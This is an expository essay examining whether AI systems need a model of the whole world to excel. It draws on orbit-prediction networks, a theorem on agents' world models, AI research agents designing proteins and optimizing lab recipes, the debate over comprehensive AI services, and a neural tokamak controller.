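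Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until some planets fell into the sun or flew away, so the researchers added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to recover from errors. They also varied how many past positions each network could use. Two are enough in principle, because over a short time step Δt

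next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and gravity determines the acceleration. A network limited to two positions has to work out something equivalent to the force. One with a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The researchers looked for both kinds of information inside the networks, again using R²:

| Positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
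|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The same kind of network therefore resembled Newton or Kepler depending on how much of the past it could use. This refutes the idea that transformers can't learn the force law, although the test was simpler than the original, with one time interval and suns of equal mass. The readout also shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it.

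The Keplerian network made the more accurate predictions, especially many steps ahead, because fitting a curve to a hundred points is less sensitive to noise than calculating from two. As with the weather networks that forecast better without the smallest scales, the model closer to the underlying physics did worse at the task. Liu and colleagues suspect that it would do better in situations unlike the training data. This is plausible, since a planet pulled by two suns does not follow an ellipse, but they did not test it.

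Other researchers had recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data in 2023, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. Vafa's team also gave small sets of orbits and forces to three chatbots, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor, even though their training text must have included Newton's law of gravity many times. Those models are now several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

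In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said that there was "a long way to go" even in basic mechanics. That is a problem for scientists who want a network to discover new laws, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know where a planet will be next week.

### What a capable agent has to model

Richens and colleagues proved that sufficiently capable agents must contain an accurate model of their environment. Their theorem is the closest formal result to the whole-world argument, and it seems to conflict with the orbit predictor's failure to learn the law of gravity. The difference comes from the theorem's requirements for an agent.

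The agent always sees which state its environment is in. It can eventually get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state immediately, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain these together or offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out repairs in a set order, or else find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

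The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 90% of the time and δ is 0.2, the agent being tested must reach it at least 72% of the time. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it meets this standard on long enough goals.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp with probability P and otherwise leaves it dark, and that the agent can always reset the lamp. An observer who doesn't know P offers the agent a choice of two goals:

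- Raise the left arm, then press the button five times, with the lamp lighting *at most* k times.
- Raise the right arm, then press the button five times, with the lamp lighting *more than* k times.

The agent can't influence the lamp beyond pressing the button, so all it can do is choose the likelier goal. Its first move reveals the choice. If P is really 0.8, a perfect agent behaves like this:

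| k | Chance of at most k lights | Chance of more than k | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 99.97% | Right arm |
| 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | Right arm |
| 2 | 5.8% | 94.2% | Right arm |
| 3 | 26.3% | 73.7% | Right arm |
| 4 | 67.2% | 32.8% | Left arm |

The agent switches arms at k = 4, which happens only if P is between about 0.69 and 0.87. The observer has therefore learned something about the lamp without seeing anyone press the button. The formula in the proof, (k − ½) divided by the number of presses, gives an estimate of 3.5/5 = 0.7. With 100 presses, the switch comes at k = 80 and the estimate is 0.795.

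Each press counts as two sub-goals (reach the button and press it, then get the right result), and raising an arm counts as one. Five presses therefore have a depth of 11, and a hundred have a depth of 201. The theorem's bound on the error, √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))], is 0.18 for five presses and 0.04 for a hundred, so the errors in both estimates are well within it.

An imperfect agent with δ = 0.2 can choose the less likely goal only when that goal's chance is at least 80% of the other's. No row of the table has chances that close, so this agent would make the same choices. Closer chances would make the switching point less exact, which is why the bound gets looser as δ rises.

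These goals are complicated because five presses can produce 32 sequences of light and dark, and each sequence counts as a separate alternative in the goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. It also covers agents that choose their actions partly at random, if δ is below ½, and agents that can't see the whole state of their environment.

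### Agents that look one step ahead

The method works because repeated presses let the observer compare P with a series of known thresholds. If the goal ends after one action, the observer can only compare actions with each other. Suppose the room has a second button, and both buttons light the lamp with the same probability. An agent told to light the lamp at the next step can act optimally by always pressing the first button, whether that probability is 1% or 99%. Its behavior is the same in both cases, so nobody can infer the probability from it.

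Richens and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. Whatever a perfect one-step agent does, its choices are consistent with an environment in which all actions have the same effects. In such an environment, any given transition could have any probability from 0 to 1.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem takes the list of states as given. The lamp's list doesn't include power cuts or bribed electricians, so the agent doesn't need to model them. If the environment is instead the whole world, the theorem applies only to an agent that is already good at reaching goals all over the world, whereas the whole-world argument is supposed to start from skill in a single domain.

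Even within the listed states, the guarantee is weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, a perfect agent at depth 201 could be off by about 0.003, three times that probability, and could treat the event as impossible. Many of the surprises that make real problems seem to depend on everything else are similarly rare.

The standard of competence is also demanding. *World Models in Pieces* shows that no agent can be uniformly reliable on all goals in a complex environment, and proposes testing which parts of the environment an agent models well. The proof by Richens and colleagues requires reliability only on the goals it uses, but those include long chained goals for every transition an observer wants to estimate.

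Agents trained for a single task can do without this. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) used simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, to test three AI systems that learn an explicit model of their environment's dynamics. Two of the systems could earn high rewards from camera images even when their models' predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts of one of these, TD-MPC2, that were trained on the task and planned with the learned dynamics alone, performance on the pole and a similar pendulum task dropped sharply. The removed parts had evidently been compensating for a poor model. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns information in an agent's choices across many goals, wherever in the system that information is stored.

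A pure predictor is even less like the theorem's agents, because it chooses no actions and always makes the same kind of prediction. The orbit network predicted only where the planets would be next. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an accurate estimate of what state comes next, and the orbit network came very close to meeting that definition for positions. Vafa and colleagues also expected a world model to help with problems outside its training, such as calculating the size of a force. Nothing in the network's training required that ability. An agent that had to steer spacecraft to many different destinations would have had much more need for it.

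## Research agents that use the predictors as tools

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure, but someone still has to pick a protein worth studying, decide what to do with the structure and arrange an experiment. Since 2025, researchers have been handing more of these steps to AI agents, which are language models (the type of AI behind chatbots) that run in a loop, writing code, starting other programs and acting on the results. An agent can use AlphaFold as a chemist uses an instrument, so a narrow predictor may end up as one part of a system that does most of a researcher's job. Whether that system still counts as narrow depends on the knowledge in its other parts.

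### The Virtual Lab

Kyle Swanson and colleagues presented an early system of this kind, the Virtual Lab, in *Nature* in July 2025. A person gives a problem to a "principal investigator" agent, which assembles a team of other agents. In this case, the problem was to design a protein that binds to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The team had agents for immunology, computational biology and machine learning, plus a critic that looked for mistakes. Although the agents had different specialties, a general language model ran them, according to CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*.

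The agents decided to design nanobodies, which are small, simple fragments of antibodies. According to Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025), they reasoned that smaller molecules are easier to model on a computer, so the predictions would be more reliable. Making that choice took some knowledge of what the prediction tools do well, which the tools themselves don't contain.

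*Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure the agents put together. It started from four known nanobodies and used three programs to choose mutations. ESM, a network trained on protein sequences, estimated whether each mutation would be plausible in a natural protein. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for groups of proteins, predicted how the mutated nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein. Rosetta, a molecular modeling program, refined the structure and estimated how strongly the two would bind. The procedure ranked the candidates by a weighted combination of the three results, and after several rounds the agents had 92 designs.

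A laboratory at CZ Biohub made and tested the nanobodies. Over 90% were soluble, and two gained the ability to bind to recent variants, one to both JN.1 and KP.3 and the other to JN.1. That is a success rate of about 2% after a few days of work by the agents. The researchers still have to find out whether these two nanobodies stop the virus from infecting cells and whether they are safe.

People chose the problem, ruled out ideas that would be impractical to test, supplied the programs the agents requested, offered guidance at key moments and did all the laboratory work, though they wrote only about 1% of the words in the project's discussions. Kim and colleagues also point out that the quality of the agents' output depends heavily on how people word the agenda.

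### Protein design by Claude

A larger study let agents make more of the decisions. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, designed new proteins to bind to 16 targets. In runs of 24 or 48 hours, the models read about each target, chose which part of its surface to aim for, installed public design programs, generated candidates and ranked the best 30, with no person involved in these decisions.

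Narrow programs did the design work. One type generates a backbone that fits against the target. Another chooses amino acids that should fold into that shape. From the sequences of the designed protein and the target, a structure predictor then predicts how the two will sit together and gives a confidence score. If it predicts the intended contact with high confidence, the design is more likely to work.

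Two independent laboratories made and tested the designs. One target clumped together and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, including at least one for 14 of the targets. On RBX1, a protein involved in breaking down other proteins, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an earlier open competition. Claude's best design for RBX1 bound about 11 times as tightly as the competition's winner when the same laboratory measured both together. But Claude's reading list included the results of that competition, and Shanehsazzadeh did not have human experts do the same job with the same tools and budget.

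The failures mostly came from the narrow programs. None of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP bound to it, though other researchers have designed proteins that do. Only 3 of 90 bound to BBF-14, an artificial protein with no evolutionary history. The predictors' median confidence scores for these targets were between 0.68 and 0.70, only slightly below the 0.72 for VEGF-A, to which 54 of 90 designs bound. The scores therefore gave little warning of failure, and Claude's wide reading did not make up for that.

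The rankings support the same conclusion. Shanehsazzadeh scored them by average precision. For each design that bound, this measure uses the share of designs ranked at or above it that bound, and the score is the average of those shares. If only the first and fourth designs on a list bound, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. Claude's rankings scored 0.48, compared with 0.35 for a random order and 0.52 for sorting by the predictors' confidence alone. Claude was instructed to rely mainly on such confidence scores, so this doesn't test its own judgment, but whatever else it considered did not improve the result.

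Those instructions were about 16,000 words long and set out what an expert knows about running a design project. Only a third covered science and design tools. The rest covered topics like pacing the budget, delegating work to other agents and checking results. Shanehsazzadeh's team revised these parts in trial runs until Claude could reliably work for the full time. The team also chose the targets and supplied up to $50,000 of computing per run.

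Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories, stresses that binding is only the first step toward a drug. It also calls the study an "open-loop experiment", because Claude never saw the results and so could not learn from its failures.

### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

Smith, Wong and colleagues from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and asked it to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). In this technique, the contents of broken-open bacteria produce a protein in a tube instead of in a living cell. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, the robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. The system had no specialized predictor like AlphaFold. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures.

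The best mixture made a standard test protein for $422 per gram. The previous record, from another laboratory, was $698. To see where the 40% saving came from, we can use

cost per gram = cost per liter / grams of protein per liter

The old recipe cost $1,676 per liter and yielded 2.4 grams. The new one yielded 3.04 grams, so it must have cost about $1,283 per liter. The higher yield alone would have cut the cost to $1,676 / 3.04, or about $551 per gram. The rest of the saving came from the $393 drop in cost per liter. Only about $65 of that drop came from the salts, sugars and other reagents that GPT-5 could vary. Most of it came from using less bacterial extract and DNA, the amounts of which were fixed by the laboratory's standard procedure.

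GPT-5 must therefore have contributed mainly to the yield, and people helped with that too. Between the third and fourth rounds, they improved the extract and the DNA, gave GPT-5 internet access and showed it the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, but nobody can say how much each change contributed. The comparison also uses the other laboratory's published figures rather than results from testing its recipe on the same equipment.

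Still, GPT-5 had suggested several of the ingredients behind that record, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA, before it saw the other laboratory's paper. Only two of its 480 plates of experiments were badly flawed. In one, a unit-conversion error left every test well with only two sugars, so no protein formed. The recipes worked less well for proteins other than the one GPT-5 had optimized them for. When the researchers tried one recipe on 12 other proteins, only six reached a level visible in a standard test.

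### Which steps needed broad knowledge

The three projects divided the work as follows:

| Step | Virtual Lab | Claude | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | People | People | People |
| Choose an approach | Agents | Claude, following written instructions | People, with GPT-5 choosing ingredients |
| Propose and assess candidates | Agents, using ESM, AlphaFold-Multimer and Rosetta | Narrow design and prediction programs | GPT-5 |
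| Make and measure them | People | Two outside laboratories | Robots, with people preparing materials |
| Revise the plan after the results | Not in the reported designs | No | GPT-5, with changes by people |

The agents used broad knowledge to choose an approach, find out about a target, operate unfamiliar software and interpret results. In protein design, they left the calculations about shape and binding to narrow tools. General chat models predict protein shapes poorly on their own. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked four of them to write out protein coordinates without tools. They scored the answers by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged between 0.15 and 0.22, depending on the model and protein set, while a random chain scored about 0.14. ESMFold, a specialized predictor, averaged between 0.75 and 0.90 on the same proteins.

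Agents still need some skill to use the tools well. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) suggests that stronger and weaker agents differ less in which tools they pick than in whether they keep to the requested design and check it before submitting it.

"Broad" here mostly means biology, chemistry and programming, which is far more than AlphaFold contains but far less than the world at large. The language models had also learned about banks and hospitals, but none of these results shows that this knowledge helped. Where facts about society mattered, people had usually dealt with them beforehand. For example, the license for the official version of AlphaFold 3 prevented Claude from using it, but Shanehsazzadeh's team had already listed programs with suitable terms.

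People also kept control of some decisions in other projects. Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates hypotheses, suggested drugs for a type of leukemia, and the drugs then showed effects in cell cultures. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that expert scientists guided this work and decided which experiments to prioritize. Eve, a robotic laboratory in Sweden, goes further in choosing its own questions, although people chose the organism it studies, brewer's yeast. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports that Eve can now identify questions about the yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the outcomes.

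### One general model or many services

Rob Bensinger expected engineers to build general reasoners before any narrow system could do all the scientific work of a hard science. The research agents are far from doing all that work, but so far they fit his forecast. To automate the steps around a narrow predictor, researchers used a general language model to plan, read papers and manage the budget, instead of building a narrow system for each task.

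The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed another way to cover a whole field in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described AI as a collection of services, each of which performs some task, such as translating a text or designing a part. One service would develop new ones when people needed something that no existing service could do. The collection could then become as capable as any general intelligence, without requiring any single service to be an agent with broad goals of its own. On this view, a Claude design project is one more service, which receives a list of targets, a budget and a deadline, returns 30 designs for each target, and stops.

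But Drexler argued that a system can have extensive knowledge of the world and still stick to a narrow task, and he gave translation as a service that such knowledge can improve. His proposal therefore mainly answers the fear that capable AI must pursue goals of its own. It would refute the whole-world argument only if every service, including the one that coordinates the others, could do its job with limited knowledge. The research agents don't meet this condition, because their coordinator is a general model. Claude designs proteins better with AlphaFold, but it still has its broad knowledge of the world.

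In *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services), Richard Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that AI services would become superhuman in many ways before any single system did. But he thought Drexler underestimated how far the services would converge on something like a single agent with goals. He argued that even if the services model described the early stages of AI well, it might not describe the period when AI becomes truly dangerous. In a later comment, which the blog Astral Codex Ten published in *Open Thread 208*, he wrote that he expected "unified non-modular AGIs", meaning general AI systems not assembled from separate parts.

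*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AIs had solved several of the field's grand challenges with far less generality than people had expected, so Ngo does not assume that every hard task needs general intelligence. He disagrees with Drexler about what happens when people combine these less general systems.

One practical reason to merge the agent and the predictors into a single network is that it would avoid losing information between them. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) points out that an agent can pass its design decisions to a narrow model only through the inputs that model accepts. If Claude learns from a paper that one part of a target moves when it binds, but the design program has no input for movement, that knowledge can't affect the design.

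*Calpha* is an early attempt to remove it. Liu's team connected a general language model to a structure-predicting network, which works from the language model's internal state instead of a written request. They hope that what the language model reads and reasons about will eventually improve the predictions, but so far it hasn't. The combined system was no more accurate than a similar specialized predictor without the language model, and it was less accurate on long proteins. Training on proteins also lowered the language model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 77.4% to 70.3%. This first version uses a fairly small language model, but it shows that merging has drawbacks too.

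However, convergence in Ngo's sense doesn't require a single network. During a 48-hour run, Claude managed a team of sub-agents, spent a budget and worked around most technical failures, all in pursuit of one goal. An outsider would have trouble distinguishing that from a single agent using tools. I think Ngo is right about how such systems behave while they run, but Drexler is also right that the task can remain bounded, since Claude's goal came from its instructions and ended with the list of designs.

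### What evidence would separate the two views

The most useful evidence would be a specialist system that matched a general one across a field's full workflow, from choosing a problem to acting on the results. Existing comparisons cover parts of that workflow, and their results vary with the part tested.

Specialized models tend to do better than general ones when the task has a defined input and output. *Rigorous Evaluation of Large Language Models for Malaria Drug Discovery* (2026) notes that general language models consistently do worse than specialized ones at predicting how molecules affect living things. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) found that small specialized models often beat much larger general ones in scientific work.

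General models have done better at interpreting experiments. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests how well models reason from images and other details of real experiments, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science-specialized models averaged 25.0%. The models also differed in other ways, so the whole difference can't be credited to broad knowledge. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that a general model did far better than a biology specialist trained on the same biological information, scoring 78.14 to the specialist's 2.57 on predicting how brightly proteins glow, for example. But the general model was also much larger, and its developers had rewritten the training examples in more fluent language.

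All agents struggle with tests that come closer to a full workflow. LatchBio's *Quantifying frontier model performance* describes 100 problems from ten areas of antibody discovery, ranging from choosing a target to reducing a drug candidate's risks before trials. Each problem requires an agent to examine experimental evidence and make a decision. The best system, Claude Opus 5, passed 53% of its attempts. Even an agent with a perfect score would have been tested only on the stages before human trials, and the trials take most of the time and money.

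A fair experiment would compare two coordinators of the same size, with the same computing budget and the same narrow tools. One would learn from general text, and the other only from biology, chemistry and programming. Both would choose problems, plan experiments and revise their plans, and laboratories would measure whether the resulting molecules did anything useful in cells or animals. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains why few people have run anything like this. Biological tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative, so reports of AI systems revising their hypotheses after experiments are still often anecdotal.

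If the specialist coordinator performed as well as the general one, systems that know little outside a field could do all of that field's work, and Bensinger's forecast would look doubtful. If the general coordinator did better, researchers could retrain it with one subject left out at a time to see which knowledge had helped. A gain from physics or statistics would support the whole-world argument much less than a gain from knowledge of people and institutions.

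Specialist products already on the market can't settle whether a coordinator needs general training. GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI announced in April 2026, is a language model with further training on 50 common biological workflows, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Starts Offering a Biology-Tuned LLM*. Because it had general training before it was specialized, its success wouldn't show that such training was unnecessary. A coordinator trained only on biology papers would be a better test, although those papers also mention patients, funding and the people who wrote them. Removing all information about the wider world would take something like the special-purpose medical language that MIRI imagined.

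## Whether success at a subtask refutes the claim

The research agents used broad knowledge to plan their projects, but the narrow predictors did their own steps very well without it. The main cases compare as follows:

| System | Inputs | Artifact | Score | What people supply | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | A protein's sequence and its relatives | Atomic coordinates | Median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms at CASP14 | Archive of solved structures, choice of protein, experiments | Proteins with two folds, single mutations, few known relatives |
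| AlphaFold 3 | Sequences, plus each ligand's atoms and bonds | Coordinates of the whole complex | 80.5% of ligands correct on PoseBusters | Drug target, candidate molecules, all testing | Unfamiliar ligands, altered binding sites |
| GraphCast | Two recent states of the atmosphere | Grid of future weather | Lower error than HRES on 90.3% of targets | Reanalysis, starting state, decisions about the forecast | Blurring, no butterfly effect, the heaviest rainstorms |
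| WeatherNext Cyclones | Current state of the atmosphere | Storm track, intensity and wind extent | Three-day Atlantic track error 18% below the official one in 2025 | Storm archive, measurements of the storm, warnings | Tracks that jump between runs |
| GNoME | A candidate crystal | Its energy | DFT confirmed over 80% of predicted stable structures | Quantum calculations, laboratory work, any use | Ordered copies of known disordered crystals |
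| Orbit predictor | Past positions of planets | Next position | Over 99.99% of the variation | Simulated solar systems | Forces |

Nearly all the failures in the last column concern the system's own subject. Better chemistry would help AlphaFold 3 with unfamiliar ligands, and better physics would help GraphCast with heavy rain, but knowledge of banks or hospitals would help with neither. GNoME comes closest to being an exception, because deciding whether a crystal is new requires knowing what chemists have already published.

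### What made the subtasks separable

The first premise of the whole-world argument, that almost anything can affect a real problem, is true of tomorrow's temperature. But a forecaster also needs to know how much accuracy is lost by leaving something out. Let Y be the right answer, X the system's inputs and W some other fact about the world. The best forecast from the inputs alone is E[Y | X], the average of Y given X. Someone who also knew W would forecast E[Y | X, W]. If the score is squared error, the penalty for not knowing W is

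penalty = average of ( E[Y | X, W] − E[Y | X] )²

This is the average squared change in the forecast from knowing W. It can be small even if W has a large effect on Y, because the inputs may already contain information about W.

Suppose, with invented figures, that soil moisture typically shifts a town's temperature by 2 degrees, and that the network receives humidity but not soil moisture. If the two have a correlation of 0.9 and the relations are linear, humidity accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in soil moisture. Leaving out soil moisture then adds 2² × (1 − 0.81) = 0.76 to the mean squared error. If everything else already causes a typical error of 2 degrees, the omission raises it to √(4 + 0.76), or about 2.2 degrees, an increase of only 0.2 even though soil moisture typically shifts the temperature by 2.

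A good average score can also hide a rare, large error. If a model misses something that shifts the temperature by 10 degrees on one day in a thousand, its mean squared error rises by 10²/1,000 = 0.1. That raises a typical error of 2 degrees to only about 2.02, even though the forecast for that day is useless. High average scores therefore show that outside facts seldom matter much to a subtask, but not that they never do.

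Even if the inputs contain most of the answer, the network has to learn how to extract it, which usually takes a lot of data. AlphaFold 3, for example, becomes steadily less accurate as complexes become less like those in its training set. Old data help only if the same laws still apply. Air obeys the same physics as it did in 1979, but shopping habits have changed, so a network trained on those from 1979 would be little use to a store today.

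Training also needs an agreed score that stands for what people want. AlphaFold 2's coordinates met this need much better than GNoME's energies.

Finally, proteins and storms don't change their behavior to defeat a prediction. Viruses come close, because natural selection favors variants that escape existing antibodies, which is why the Virtual Lab had to look for new nanobodies. The rules of chess and Go limit what an opponent can do, but an opponent can still find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program that won over 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. It won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing well.

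Few scientific problems meet all these conditions, which probably explains why AlphaFold has so few equals. Measurements at the frontier of a science are scarce and come without explanations, unlike the text used to train a chatbot, which already contains its writers' understanding. AlphaFold 2's designers made up for limited data by building what they knew about proteins into the network. Designing a network this way takes expertise in both the science and machine learning.

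Most work outside science is even further from meeting the conditions. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* contrasts chess, where the rules are simple and the players can see the whole board, with tasks such as running an organization or inventing a technology. These tasks depend on trial and error and on knowledge in private databases and people's heads. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials while looking for a light-bulb filament. The essay also predicts that AI will level off near human performance on many tasks once it has learned what people know. That reasoning doesn't apply to GraphCast, which learned from weather records rather than from forecasters' writing.

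People can create some of these conditions, as they did with the Protein Data Bank and CASP. If drug companies pooled their private structures, or laboratories agreed on a test for whether a crystal is really new, more subtasks would become separable. The list of conditions comes from a handful of systems whose results were already known, so it needs testing on problems that no machine has solved.

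### Calling every success a subtask

A defender of the whole-world argument can reply that none of these systems mastered a domain. AlphaFold 2 doesn't choose which protein to study, and WeatherNext Cyclones doesn't issue warnings. This is correct, so their success doesn't refute the claim if "domain" means a whole job.

But defenders could give the same reply to any success. Structure prediction looked like a field of its own before AlphaFold, since biologists had spent decades on it and held an international contest in it. If a narrow system someday ran entire drug projects, somebody could call that a subtask of medicine. The claim can't be tested if its defenders redefine its main term after each result. They can also make it true but trivial by stretching the domain. If weather forecasting includes persuading a mayor to evacuate a town, then it requires knowledge of people by definition.

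The remedy is to fix the boundary before anyone sees the result. Both sides would have to agree whose work the system must match, what those people deliver and how to judge it. They could start from existing job descriptions, such as those in O*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists the tasks of each occupation. Some boundaries already exist because people drew them for other reasons, or wrote them down as predictions:

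| Boundary | When people set it | Has a narrow system reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a protein's structure from its sequence, as judged by CASP | 1994 | Largely, for single proteins |
| Beat the official forecasts of hurricane track and intensity | Before the 2025 season | Yes for most track forecasts; roughly level on intensity in the Atlantic |
| Develop a drug that passes trials and wins approval | 1962, when US law began to require proof that drugs work | No |
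| Do all the scientific work of one hard science | 2023, by Rob Bensinger | No |

Researchers set the CASP task 26 years before AlphaFold 2's result, so they couldn't have narrowed it to fit the system. The result refutes the claim that a narrow system can't excel at a hard scientific problem chosen by specialists. Bensinger knew about AlphaFold 2 when he set his boundary, but that doesn't make the boundary unfair to later systems. Nothing in the table counts against his version of the claim.

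### What people supplied

Another reply is that these systems seem to work without a model of the world only because people did the modeling for them and chose the questions they answer. GraphCast learned from data made with a physics-based model, and AlphaFold 2 learned from the results of decades of laboratory work.

Human specialists depend on others too. A hurricane forecaster didn't build the satellites or derive the equations of fluid motion, and a crystallographer buys chemicals from suppliers whose business she knows little about, but we still say they excel at their work. If relying on other people's knowledge disqualified a machine, it would also disqualify every human expert.

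GraphCast and GNoME can't investigate their own errors as a human expert can. A forecaster who moves to another country's weather service can ask how its data differ from what she is used to, but GraphCast can't. According to *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024), GraphCast is less accurate when its starting data come from an analysis system that differs systematically from the one behind its training data. Engineers had to notice the problem and train the network further. Similarly, GNoME couldn't notice that its calculations ignored disorder, so chemists had to point that out.

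People supply the knowledge in the training data and the network's design only once. The finished network can then make millions of predictions without further help of that kind, and it contains no more knowledge of the wider world than its designers built in or it learned from the data. But people must keep choosing targets, checking inputs and judging results. A machine that took over these tasks would need much of the knowledge that people now bring to them, as the research agents did.

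The reply weakens the whole-world argument more than it supports it, because that argument is about what an *AI* must model. Suppose a team of chemists and AlphaFold 3 can do something that requires knowledge of the wider world. If the chemists have that knowledge, AlphaFold 3 doesn't need it. People worried about AI risk should also prefer this arrangement, since a system that models only molecules has no way to plan around its operators.

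### Predicting and steering

AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast also don't act on their predictions. Most of the examples that make the whole-world argument persuasive involve acting to bring about an outcome, such as the chess player who bribes the referee. A defender can say that the argument was always about systems that act, so the success of pure predictors doesn't refute it.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, define intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, they add in the book's online material that hard prediction can itself require steering, because someone who wants to predict the physical world accurately may need to run experiments. If so, a good enough predictor would have to choose actions, and the distinction between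 AlphaFold and an agent would become less clear as predictors improved.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this shows only that systems unable to act can't make certain predictions, which doesn't unite the two abilities. A weather model that could run experiments might be more accurate than one that couldn't, but it still wouldn't control the weather. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it.

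The cases offer some support to both sides. Hurricane forecasts improve when planes collect data inside the storm, and somebody has to decide where to send the planes. GNoME's rounds of prediction and checking were a simple form of what Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which is running experiments to predict better. But gathering information requires broad knowledge only if the useful information could be anywhere. The only actions available to GNoME were calculations on crystals, so it needed no knowledge of anything else.

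The weaker part of Reason's wider case is its claim that language models predict without steering, and that the parts of AI agents that set goals and plan rely on traditional, interpretable techniques. In the protein-design study, Claude chose where on each target to aim and how to spend its time, and nobody had written those plans into a conventional program. So a network trained to predict text can evidently be the part of a system that steers.

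### A narrow system that steers

Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne built a narrow system that acts on the physical world by controlling a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research. Magnetic coils hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons, away from the machine's walls. The plasma is unstable, so the coil voltages need constant correction. Engineers traditionally designed separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and had to redo much of that work for a new shape.

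Jonas Degrave and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these controllers with one neural network. It receives 92 measurements of magnetic fields and currents and sets the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. The team trained it in a physics simulator. At each step the program gave the network a reward r, which was higher the closer the plasma came to the properties the engineers had asked for. Training adjusted the weights to increase the expected total

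r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The network therefore learned to accept a small loss now if it prevented a larger one later, which is what distinguishes steering from reacting.

The network then ran on the real tokamak without further training. It produced several plasma shapes, including long, thin ones and one with a snowflake-like magnetic field, and held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. But people wrote the simulator, chose the shapes, and designed the training to keep the network away from conditions the simulator represented badly. A conventional controller started each plasma before the network took over.

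The plasma controller is a counterexample to the objection that narrow systems can only predict. It makes thousands of decisions to bring about an outcome in the physical world, using inputs about only one machine. The theorem about capable agents suggests that a sufficiently flexible controller would contain a world model. If this one has one, it needs to cover only the plasma and the coils.

Arbital's distinction could reconcile the controller's success with the claim. The controller works in a realistic domain, like the robot driver who can only steer, accelerate and brake. It can set 19 voltages, but it can't redesign the tokamak or hire an engineer. On this view, a system that chose from every option in reality would still need to know about all of reality.

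But a larger set of options doesn't always contain a better one. The controller has a tenth of a millisecond between decisions, and nothing outside the building could affect the plasma in time to help, so even an agent that could act elsewhere in the world would have to use the coils. The second premise, that the best solution could involve any part of the world, is false for some real outcomes, especially those that have to happen quickly and in one place. It is much more plausible for an outcome like cheap fusion power, which depends on materials, money, regulators and decades of engineering.

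### What defenders of the risk case concede

Some of the people most worried about AI have considered exempting narrow systems from the restrictions they propose. In *Time* in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He wrote that, if he could write the laws freely, he might make one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, and not on internet text or to the point of talking or planning. He would drop the exception at once if it complicated the halt. He wanted it partly because biology might lead to ways of making people more intelligent, which he considered a better hope than building a very intelligent machine.

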